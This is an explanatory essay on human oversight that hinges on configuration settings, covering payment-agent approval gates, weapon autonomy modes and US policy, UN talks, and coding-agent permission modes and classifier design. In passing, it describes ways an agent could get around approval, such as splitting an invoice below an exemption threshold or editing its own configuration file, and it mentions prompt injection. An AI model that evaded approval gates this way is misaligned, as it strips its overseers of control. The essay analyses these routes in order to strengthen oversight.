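# Human oversight that a software setting can switch off

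## What does it mean for human oversight to depend on a software setting?

Human oversight means that people monitor, approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. Armies promise it for weapons, software companies for coding agents, banks for trading systems, and platforms for the removal of posts. Such a promise is an oversight commitment, whether it is made in a law, a contract or a company policy. In modern software, the person's role often depends on a configuration value that somebody can change in seconds without changing the promise.

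A hypothetical furniture wholesaler receives about 900 invoices a month and pays them with an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that it can operate. The wholesaler's payment policy, which its bank and auditors have read, contains the sentence "A member of the finance team approves every payment." Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reported that BILL, Visa and Billtrust had launched a live pilot of a similar system, in which agents start and complete payments of approved invoices through suppliers' portals.

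### Where the gate sits

An invoice for £4,180 arrives by email. The model matches it to an order and proposes calling the tool `send_payment` with the payee, account number and amount. No money has moved yet, because a model's output is only text until other software acts on it. Engineers call that software the harness, and it holds the tools, the passwords and the rules for using them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists approval gates among the parts of the harness, alongside cost limits, monitoring and retries.

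An approval gate is the point in a program where an action waits for a decision before the program carries it out. At the wholesaler, one line controls it:

`"send_payment": True`

The line imitates a real toolkit, documented in LangChain's *Human in the loop*, in which developers list tools and set a value for each. After the model responds and before any tool runs, the software checks every proposed call against the list. If the tool's value is True, the software saves the state of the work, halts, and shows the call to a reviewer, who can approve, edit or reject it. If the value is False, the software makes the payment without review, even though the model, the invoice and the bank credentials are the same.

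So the gate depends only on the list and the proposed call, not on the payment policy. The policy is in a separate document, which stays the same whichever value the line holds.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of control software for robots, shows how much can depend on one such component. The software blocked 100% of the high-risk requests that lacked approval when the approval interface was in place, and none of them when it was removed. The system therefore had no other safeguard that stopped these requests. The researchers drew the approvals at random, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well people decide.

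### In, on and out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person had to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise the action; and machine learning, where people's responses helped to train the system. Writers therefore use it loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define it more clearly, by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override the result. Baum and Laux call the first position a gate and the second a switch.

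When the line is set to True, the wholesaler's clerk is in the loop, and the invoice stays unpaid if she goes home early. If the line is set to False but the harness displays each payment for ten minutes beside a cancel button, she is on the loop, and the money leaves if she goes home early. Without the display, she is out of the loop, because the agent pays and nobody is in a position to stop it. She may still review the week's payments on Friday, when it is too late to stop them. Baum and Laux would count that as a delayed form of being on the loop, because she can change how the agent treats later invoices.

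The agent can pay under all of these arrangements. Setting the line to True leaves that ability in place, and the company promises not to use it without asking. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* draws the same distinction for weapons. Some could operate fully autonomously, but armed forces hold them to a more limited role "by doctrine and policy alone".

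The wholesaler could have withheld the ability instead. Microsoft sells an invoice agent with its Business Central accounting software, and promises in its *FAQ for Payables Agent* that the agent only creates drafts and never posts an invoice without explicit human approval. An agent that can only draft is safer than one that can pay but pauses first. But permissions are settings too. According to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent*, the agent's default permissions cover only what invoice processing requires, and an administrator can disable the agent, add permissions and enable it again. Whether any combination of permissions would let this agent post an invoice depends on Microsoft's code. In general, though, if permissions withhold an ability, oversight still depends on a setting, on a different screen that fewer people may be able to access.

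### How the person disappears while the rule stays

The crudest method is to turn the approval gate off. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* describes an agent toolkit in which each tool can have a parameter set to either "always_require" or "never_require". At the wholesaler, changing the setting from True to False puts the tool in an auto-approve mode, in which its actions go ahead without a person's decision.

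A default can have the same effect without anyone changing the line. Suppose the wholesaler adds a second tool, for card payments, and nobody writes an entry for it. LangChain's gate stops only calls that match an entry, so card payments go through without approval. Chaganti notes in *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* that a tool gets "never_require" when its developer specifies nothing. *Per-tool approval mode*, a proposal for the Drupal web-publishing system, would instead require approval for every call to a tool that nobody has configured. Defaults also determine who can approve. In Microsoft's finance software, assigned approvers can approve documents they submitted themselves until an administrator forbids it, according to Microsoft's *Configure approval processes in a workflow*.

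Exemptions can reduce human oversight even while the approval gate stays on. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out an order of evaluation for gates in which the harness first blocks whatever a "deny" rule covers, then lets through whatever an "allow" rule covers, and sends the rest to a person. Each new exemption therefore leaves that person less to review. Microsoft's examples include automatic approval of expense reports under $100 and, in *Configure approval steps in a workflow*, an approval step that runs only for purchase requests above $10,000. A gap in the rules can also create an exemption by accident. One contributor to the user forum thread *Workflow escalation to next level in hierarchy* reports that when the step for small amounts was missing, the system automatically approved a $500 request.

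Widening an exemption can override a decision that a person has already made. Suppose the wholesaler exempts payments under £1,000, so the £4,180 invoice needs the clerk's approval. Before she reviews it, a colleague raises the limit to £5,000. The clerk then spots a wrong account number and clicks "reject". LangChain warns that its software tests the condition again when the agent resumes, and if the call is now exempt, "the tool runs and the reviewer's answer is ignored, even a reject." The money would go to the wrong account while the clerk believed she had stopped the payment.

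A time limit can turn silence into approval. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, a department has seven calendar days to confirm that goods arrived or give a reason not to pay. If it does neither, the university approves an invoice under $5,000 for payment. University of Hawaii's *Automated Approval* describes two parameters for purchases on procurement cards, one that enables automatic approval and one that sets the number of days. When the days run out, the system approves the purchase, unless it is a capital purchase, and sends an informational notice to the fiscal officer who would have decided. In Baum and Laux's terms, the time limit has moved that officer from in the loop to on the loop. Silence can also lead to rejection. In Microsoft's example, an unanswered request passes from one approver to another and is then rejected, but an administrator selects that final action.

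Human oversight can also fail without any change to a setting, through rubber-stamping, which is approving by habit without examining what one approves. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompt after prompt until they no longer pay close attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a failure in the software, where an approval step records a click that could not have altered the action. It proposes following one action from start to finish to check whether the person could see the relevant evidence beforehand and whether they could stop that exact action.

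### Who can make the change, and who would notice

Sometimes the reviewer can switch off the oversight. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a setting in Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents, that makes an agent pause before a sensitive step such as processing a payment. The person who receives the request can approve it, deny it, or approve for the whole session. A clerk with forty invoices to process has an obvious reason to approve for the whole session, since it saves her from answering each request.

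Administrators usually have more control. For the Payables Agent, Microsoft separates users who may change the configuration from users who may only review the agent's work. That separation is useful, although at a firm as small as the wholesaler, one person may well hold both roles.

Suppliers decide which settings exist. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, prompts drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot* (2023), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, learned that Tesla had introduced a configuration that let drivers go for extended periods without the prompt. In its order to Tesla, NHTSA (2023) expressed concern that owners might be able to make the change themselves. Other road users would have no way of telling if an owner had done so.

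The automated system can sometimes remove or avoid the need for human approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking approvals and considering automatic promotion for any type of action that users always approve, so a program could extend the exempt list from its own records. The model also writes the details of the proposed action, which can determine whether an exemption applies. If payments under £1,000 were exempt, an agent could split the £4,180 invoice into five payments of £836, and the clerk would not be asked to approve any of them. An agent with permission to edit the configuration file could change the setting itself.

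The supplier waiting for its £4,180 and the bank would probably not notice that human approval had been switched off, because they see the money arrive either way. People inside the company are more likely to notice, but they may not. In *Auto approval rules created under 500 pounds*, a post on an Oracle user forum, a customer explains that the firm set up a rule in 2018 to approve invoices under £500 automatically. The firm no longer wanted the rule, but it was still operating, and the customer could not find where the software kept it. Some products record changes to settings. For example, Sage Intacct's *Accounts Payable* describes an audit log of changes to the settings that let an absent approver hand invoices to a colleague. Such a log helps if somebody reads it and if the people who can change the settings cannot also edit the log.

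### Verifiable, tamper-evident, hard to reverse

A company that wants others to believe its oversight commitment can try to give it three properties, which are easy to run together.

A commitment is verifiable if someone other than the party that made it can check whether it was kept. Zhu and Cai use the word similarly for AI agents, requiring evidence from outside the model's own account of what it did. Suppose the wholesaler lets its bank send an observer to sit beside the clerk for a day and watch her examine and approve each payment. The bank can check the promise for that day. But the observer leaves no protected record that would expose later tampering, and an administrator can still change True to False the next morning.

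A control is tamper-evident if changing a record or setting leaves a trace that an inspector will find. Suppose the wholesaler moves the setting to a physical switch under a numbered seal, in a room that only its own staff may enter. Anyone who flips the switch must break the seal, and the wholesaler's internal inspector will see the broken seal. But the control is still easy to reverse, because breaking the seal takes a second. It is also not verifiable, because the bank cannot enter the room and an intact seal would not prove that the clerk had looked at anything.

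Human oversight is hard to reverse when removing the human takes time, several people, new equipment or an outsider's consent. The wholesaler might route payments through a terminal that sends nothing until the clerk presses a key. If the only way to drop that step is to install a different terminal, which takes six weeks to arrive, nobody will remove the clerk on a busy afternoon. But if the new terminal looks identical and the company keeps no record of the swap, an inspector will find no trace of it, and the bank could not tell before or after the swap whether anyone was pressing the key.

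The wholesaler's actual control, one word in a file, has none of these properties.

### Why organisations want to be able to change it

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats an agent's autonomy as "a configurable parameter of the harness", which operators adjust for each task, tool and policy. There are good reasons to build it this way, so the adjustable setting is not a sign of bad faith.

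The most obvious reason to exempt some actions from approval is the time that reviewing them takes. If the clerk spends three minutes on each of 900 invoices a month, the work takes 45 hours, much of it spent on routine bills. Zhu and Cai observe that confirming every action can eliminate the value of delegating. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, and recommends reserving human decisions for points that reflect the action's risk and reversibility. A longer exempt list could also improve safety, because a clerk may read thirty unusual invoices more carefully than 900 of every kind.

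Emergencies are another reason to have such a setting. The clerk may be in hospital on the day a supplier threatens to stop deliveries. Military emergencies can leave much less time. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons allowed human-supervised systems to select and engage targets, other than people, when defending crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. But an emergency does not always require removing human approval. Sage Intacct's delegation feature sends an absent approver's invoices to another person and stops automatically when the absence ends.

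The remaining reason is trust that grows with experience. An interviewee from the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted humans in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The Singapore document likewise has developers relax approval requirements on the basis of demonstrated performance, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This seems right, but much depends on what counts as a demonstration. If the evidence is that the clerk approved the last 500 payments, the agent may be reliable, or she may have stopped checking after about 60. A rule that exempts whatever people always approve would remove her in either case.

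## How easily can a weapon be switched from human approval to autonomous fire?

An autonomous weapon usually means one that, once activated, selects a target and fires at it without further human action. Many weapons that wait for a person's approval already perform most of these steps. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argued that if a weapon can find, track, identify, group and rank targets, and can carry out the attack once it receives a "go" signal, then converting it to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch." They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want a ban on autonomous weapons.

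### What the weapon must already be able to do

Suppose an armed drone is circling above a road. Software on board marks four moving shapes in the camera feed as vehicles, tracks them, labels two as tanks and puts the nearer tank first on a list. It then draws a box around that tank on a screen fifteen kilometres away, where an operator presses a button marked "engage", and the drone dives. The button is an approval gate, like the one in the furniture wholesaler's payment software, and it comes after the software has done almost all the work. A programmer would remove the gate by making the software send the first item on the list straight to the code that starts the dive.

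A software setting can switch a drone from human approval to autonomous fire only if the drone has sensors that can pick out a target without human help, software that can tell a tank from a tractor, and rules for choosing among several tanks and holding fire when there are none. Its computer must also control the attack. If the operator's trigger closes a firing circuit that the computer cannot control, changing the software will not let the drone fire on its own.

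Many weapons lack some of the capabilities needed for autonomous fire. A soldier steers a wire-guided missile by eye, and a cheap drone that streams video to a pilot's goggles may have no software for recognising objects. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that explodes on impact, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but an operator largely piloted them until the final dive, according to Just Security. A weapon like that can follow a target but cannot search for one, so switching off the operator's approval would not enable it to find and attack targets on its own.

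Gubrud and Altmann expected such gaps to narrow. They thought converting remotely controlled vehicles that already carry sophisticated sensors and general-purpose computers might only require installing new software. That is more work than flipping a switch, but software that recognises vehicles in video is far easier to obtain now than in 2013.

The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, seem to come close to being weapons that a software setting alone could switch to autonomous fire. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate in groups, and Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop". But Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described a stricter arrangement, in which the operator makes the final decision once the drone has found a possible target. Just Security attributes this to both the system's design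 and operating procedure. How much of it depends on a single setting is not public. The Israeli Harpy needs no conversion, because it has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s.

Before letting a weapon fire without approval, a sensible army would want evidence that it works well that way. Gubrud and Altmann thought that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing under autonomous control, and that a state would struggle to hide activity on that scale. This is a good reason to think that a ban could have some effect, but an army could gather much of the evidence while humans still approve each attack. Each time an operator accepts or rejects the computer's first choice, the army learns more about how often the computer would have been right. A few thousand of these decisions could supply much of the evidence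 without one autonomous shot. They would not show how a swarm behaves when nobody intervenes, or how the software copes with an enemy who has learned to fool it, but an army that was losing a war might switch to autonomous fire without knowing either.

### Guns and missiles with an automatic mode

Some weapons have been built with this switch on the operator's console for decades. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles at close range. In automatic mode it searches for approaching objects, determines whether they are threats, and fires. In manual mode it makes the same assessment, but a sailor must fire. Patriot, the American air defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must order each launch, and an automatic mode in which the system engages threats unless an operator stops it. Crews need the automatic modes because a missile may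 be seconds away and others may be right behind it. Even Gubrud and Altmann would exempt such defences from a ban, if a person supervises them and the system delays firing as long as a human decision is still possible.

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case the crew fired the missile, according to the summary of the official British inquiry that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, though writers often cite both cases as examples of a machine firing by itself. According to the summary, the Patriot computer classified a returning Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to act. They launched in what they took to be self-defence and killed both airmen.

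So a human was in the loop, and it did not help. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it had to reach its headquarters through a neighbouring unit. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, which has probably added to the confusion.)

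The second case fits the usual story better. In early April a battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in detail in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. It was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer, intending only to prepare, ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", and the system launched. In Scharre's account, taking the launchers off standby had become the same as approving fire, and the people involved did not realise that the order would do this.

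The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. That advice applies to both incidents. Locking the system in semi-automatic mode might have saved the F/A-18, but a person made the decision to fire on the Tornado, whose crew died.

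### When the radio link fails

A drone that needs a person's approval to attack needs a communication link to that person. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals heavily, and when jamming cuts the link, the person can no longer approve an attack. The drone's designers have to decide in advance whether it will then turn back, circle until the signal returns, crash, or go on with the attack. That choice is also a setting, and where jamming is constant, it may matter more than the button on the operator's screen.

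Continuing an attack after the drone loses its link to the operator is easiest to defend when a person has already picked the target. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but Just Security reports that each drone could adjust its path after losing the pilot's signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. The more the drone has to work out after the link fails, the less of the attack the operator has decided. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. A person chose the formation, but it is unclear whether that choice covers a search for each tank separately.

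Jamming also defeats the weaker kind of oversight, in which a supervisor can only cancel an attack, because the supervisor needs the link as much as an approver does. When the link drops, the supervisor goes from being on the loop to being out of it, even though nobody has changed a setting. Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable keeps the pilot connected but adds weight and reduces range.

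Claims that drones have already attacked without a human decision are hard to confirm. *New Scientist* reported in October 2023 that Saker, the Ukrainian company that developed the Scout drone, said the drone had done so on a small scale, against vehicles. Saker has a commercial interest in the claim, and no independent investigator seems to have confirmed that the drone chose its own target in any particular strike. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to select and engage targets without an operator. That description comes from Russia's enemy, and even if the drone has those abilities, a person may still have chosen the targets it attacked.

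There is a similar dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Investigators can learn from wreckage what a drone's software was capable of, but perhaps not whether anyone approved the attack. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a recording device to settle such disputes.

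### What the American rule requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, which then picks individual targets itself. The directive does not define "appropriate." According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the weapon operates.

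Pentagon officials do not always describe the rule this way. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed official who cited the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." Whether or not it is true of American practice, that claim is a poor description of the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how to get one approved.

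Approval requires two senior reviews. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering in the second review, before the weapon enters service. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it would have to stop.

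Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, provided that they have no mode intended for autonomous use;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
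- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel targets", but these can have people inside. The Pentagon's dictionary defines materiel to include aircraft, ships and tanks, so the Tornado was a materiel target even though it carried two men.

### Does a change of mode trigger a new review?

Once senior reviewers have approved a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, an operator can usually switch between them without another review, because the review covers the weapon as a whole. Whether other changes need a new review depends on who makes them and how large they are.

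| Change | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator selects an autonomous mode that the reviewers have approved | No |
| A commander uses an exempt defensive weapon for an attack outside the exemption | Yes |
| Engineers add an autonomous mode to a semi-autonomous weapon | Yes, unless the intended use is exempt |
| Engineers update the software or target list of an approved weapon | Only if the change is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval |

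The last row leaves the most room for argument, since somebody inside the Pentagon has to decide what is substantial. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons has a less obvious weakness, because they are defined by what they are *intended* to do, while autonomous weapons are defined by what they *can* do. A drone that could attack alone, but that the armed forces intend to use only with human approval, arguably meets both definitions. Such a drone, which is the kind of weapon that worried Gubrud and Altmann, does not have to go through the review if its developers say that it has no mode intended for autonomous use.

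Testing rules fill part of the gap. The directive requires the Department of Defense to check later software changes for damage to critical safety features and to identify any new "operating states", meaning conditions the system can be in. Each new or revised state needs whatever additional testing the Pentagon's director of operational testing requires. If engineers change the table of which states can lead to which others, the whole system may have to go through operational testing again. In the F/A-18 case, that table would have had to show what happened when the launchers went from standby to ready while the system was in automatic mode. So testers ought to notice a software change that creates a new way to fire, even if it never reaches the senior reviewers. But they may have less capacity to do so. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*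 (2026) reported that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds.

For safety reasons, the directive also makes weapons easier to change. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. These features are necessary, but they also help someone who wants to remove the human from the decision to fire. The directive's anti-tamper measures protect against unauthorised interference, so they do not stop a commander who has the authority to change the mode.

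The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. It lets Congress object, but only after the waiver has been granted. Section 1061 does not require notice when a weapon is found to be exempt or when its mode is changed in the field.

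Outsiders cannot tell whether the review stops bad designs, approves everything, or hardly ever takes place. Breaking Defense, writing about the 2023 revision, discussed an earlier Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet gone through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Breaking Defense added that more recent statements had been more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that the department had disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

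### The order to revise the directive

The directive itself is fairly easy to change because it is department policy, not a statute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

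The memorandum does not prescribe the new wording. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for reliable, controllable systems. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Having a person on the loop would satisfy this definition. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's approval, which bears on AI companies' attempts to restrict military use of their models.

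Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later (Gallego, 2026). He asked for answers by 26 June on how the new text would prevent friendly fire, how the department was protecting civilians, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also raised a less discussed danger, that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing the wrong people so that the host country would expel American forces. Gallego told NOTUS the following week that Hegseth's office had not replied, though the deadline had not yet passed.

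Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military would put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and that Congress now had a chance to write the human role into law. Armies do have strong reasons to avoid weapons that malfunction, but reliability answers only part of Gallego's concern because a reliable weapon can still fire without anyone's approval.

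The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without releasing it, so it is unclear whether the 2023 wording still applies. The Pentagon has meanwhile continued planning for the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a memo of 30 November under which a new command for autonomous and robotic forces would begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

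Congress could make the rule harder to reverse. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would put both the review and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require supervision by human operators, a means of stopping the weapon, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of how it selected targets. A later secretary could not remove these requirements by reissuing a directive, and the records might show who or what had chosen a target. The draft would also ban letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For conventional weapons, these provisions would ensure that a person supervises and can intervene, but they would not require a person's approval before the weapon fires.

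### The Geneva talks

International law has no specific rule on this either. States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. A group of government experts did preparatory work for three years and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. ThePrint reported that a draft from that process called for "context appropriate human judgment and control".

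The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide the next step. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording was weakened during the final night. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", then simply an "instrument". Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

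States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will run until 2028. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) described the result more hopefully, as a pledge to develop new rules within two years. Both descriptions fit because the text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

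The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had pressed for a protocol. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues mainly that people who use these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and for limits on the rest. States that want a treaty share much of this reasoning. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

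The opponents argue partly that existing humanitarian law already applies to any weapon, however it chooses targets. They also cite competition. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some US defence leaders have suggested that the country may have to build them if its competitors do. That fear is harder to dismiss when a software setting can remove human approval, because a state that kept a person in the loop could not be sure that its rivals had done the same.

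It also limits what a treaty could achieve by banning the capability. Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and thought states would reject the intrusive inspections needed even to try. They concluded that a treaty would have to provide for checking, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it. The draft phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" would not necessarily require such an order, so a state could comply while keeping an autonomous mode installed and using it in some contexts.

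## How do approval settings in coding agents work, and who turns them off?

The companies that sell coding agents document the option to let them act without a person's approval. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a user presses Shift+Tab to switch between modes that ask for approval and modes that don't, and a line at the bottom of the screen shows the current mode.

A coding agent is an AI agent that uses a programmer's tools, often on her computer and with her access rights. Suppose the furniture wholesaler's only developer asks an agent to find out why the invoicing program sometimes adds the wrong sales tax. The agent reads source files, edits two of them, runs the tests, installs a missing package and uploads the corrected code to the company's shared repository. It may then propose a change to the production database, the live one that holds customers' invoices.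 The agent performs many of these steps through the shell, the text interface for giving commands to an operating system.

Coding agents ask permission mainly because they can use the shell, which lets them do nearly anything the developer could do, including deleting her files or publishing the company's customer list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might try something harmful. It may take more initiative than the user wanted, or misjudge how much an action will affect. Text planted in a file or web page may hijack it, an attack called prompt injection. It may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time.

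### From asking every time to never asking

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, four of which run from the most human approval to the least. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. (Settings files still call this mode `default`, though it no longer is the default.)

In accept-edits mode, the agent can also create, edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. The developer reviews the changes afterwards, usually with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Anthropic (2026) tightened this mode in June so that Claude Code asks before writing certain files that can run code, such as the scripts a shell runs when it starts.

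Auto mode replaces most of the remaining prompts with a second model, the classifier, which approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In bypass mode, neither a person nor a classifier reviews actions before they run. Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, and a user has to enable it when starting the program. The first time, she has to accept responsibility in a dialog. Claude Code saves her answer and skips the dialog in later sessions.

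If the wholesaler's developer has added no rules of her own, the modes treat her agent's proposals like this:

| Proposed action | Manual | Accept edits | Auto | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a source file | Asks | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Asks | Asks | Classifier decides | Runs |
| Change the production database | Asks | Asks | Classifier blocks by default | Runs |
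| Delete her home folder | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |

The last row describes a prompt that serves as a safeguard against disasters. According to Anthropic, this prompt expires after two minutes in auto and bypass modes, and Claude Code then refuses the command. In the University of Hawaii's purchasing system, by contrast, a lack of response counts as approval. Users can turn off this safeguard too, at least in bypass mode, by setting a variable that was added in a recent version and has "even more dangerously" in its name.

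The other two modes are plan mode and "don't ask" mode. In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the developer accepts it. The first option she usually sees accepts the plan and switches to auto mode, so one click can approve an afternoon's work. "Don't ask" mode refuses every action that would otherwise have produced a prompt. It suits scripts that run overnight, and it lets a company remove the prompts without letting the agent do more.

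Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has traditionally used two settings. One limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach, and the other determines when it must ask for approval. The agent can then work without interruption inside a sandbox, an area whose limits the operating system enforces, and ask only when it needs to leave. Codex also has Auto-review and Full Access modes, which Anthropic tested alongside Claude Code's auto and bypass modes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code has a sandbox too, separate from its permission modes. Once a bad command has been approved, the sandbox matters more than the prompts because it limits what the command can damage.

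### What replaces the person

In auto mode, a proposed action passes through a fixed sequence:

1. Claude Code checks the action against the rules that the user and her organisation have written. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule, such as one for a single test command, lets it run.
2. If no rule applies, reading and ordinary edits inside the project folder go ahead. Anthropic reasons that the developer can review such edits through version control. Files that hold the agent's own configuration are an exception and go to the classifier.
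3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests. A fast first stage gives a one-word answer, yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the doubtful ones. The second stage allows many harmless actions that the first would have blocked, but also lets a few more dangerous ones through.

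The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or reasoning. Anthropic left these out so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the user had already agreed. The classifier also does not receive the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of a web page, because hostile instructions are most likely to arrive that way. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

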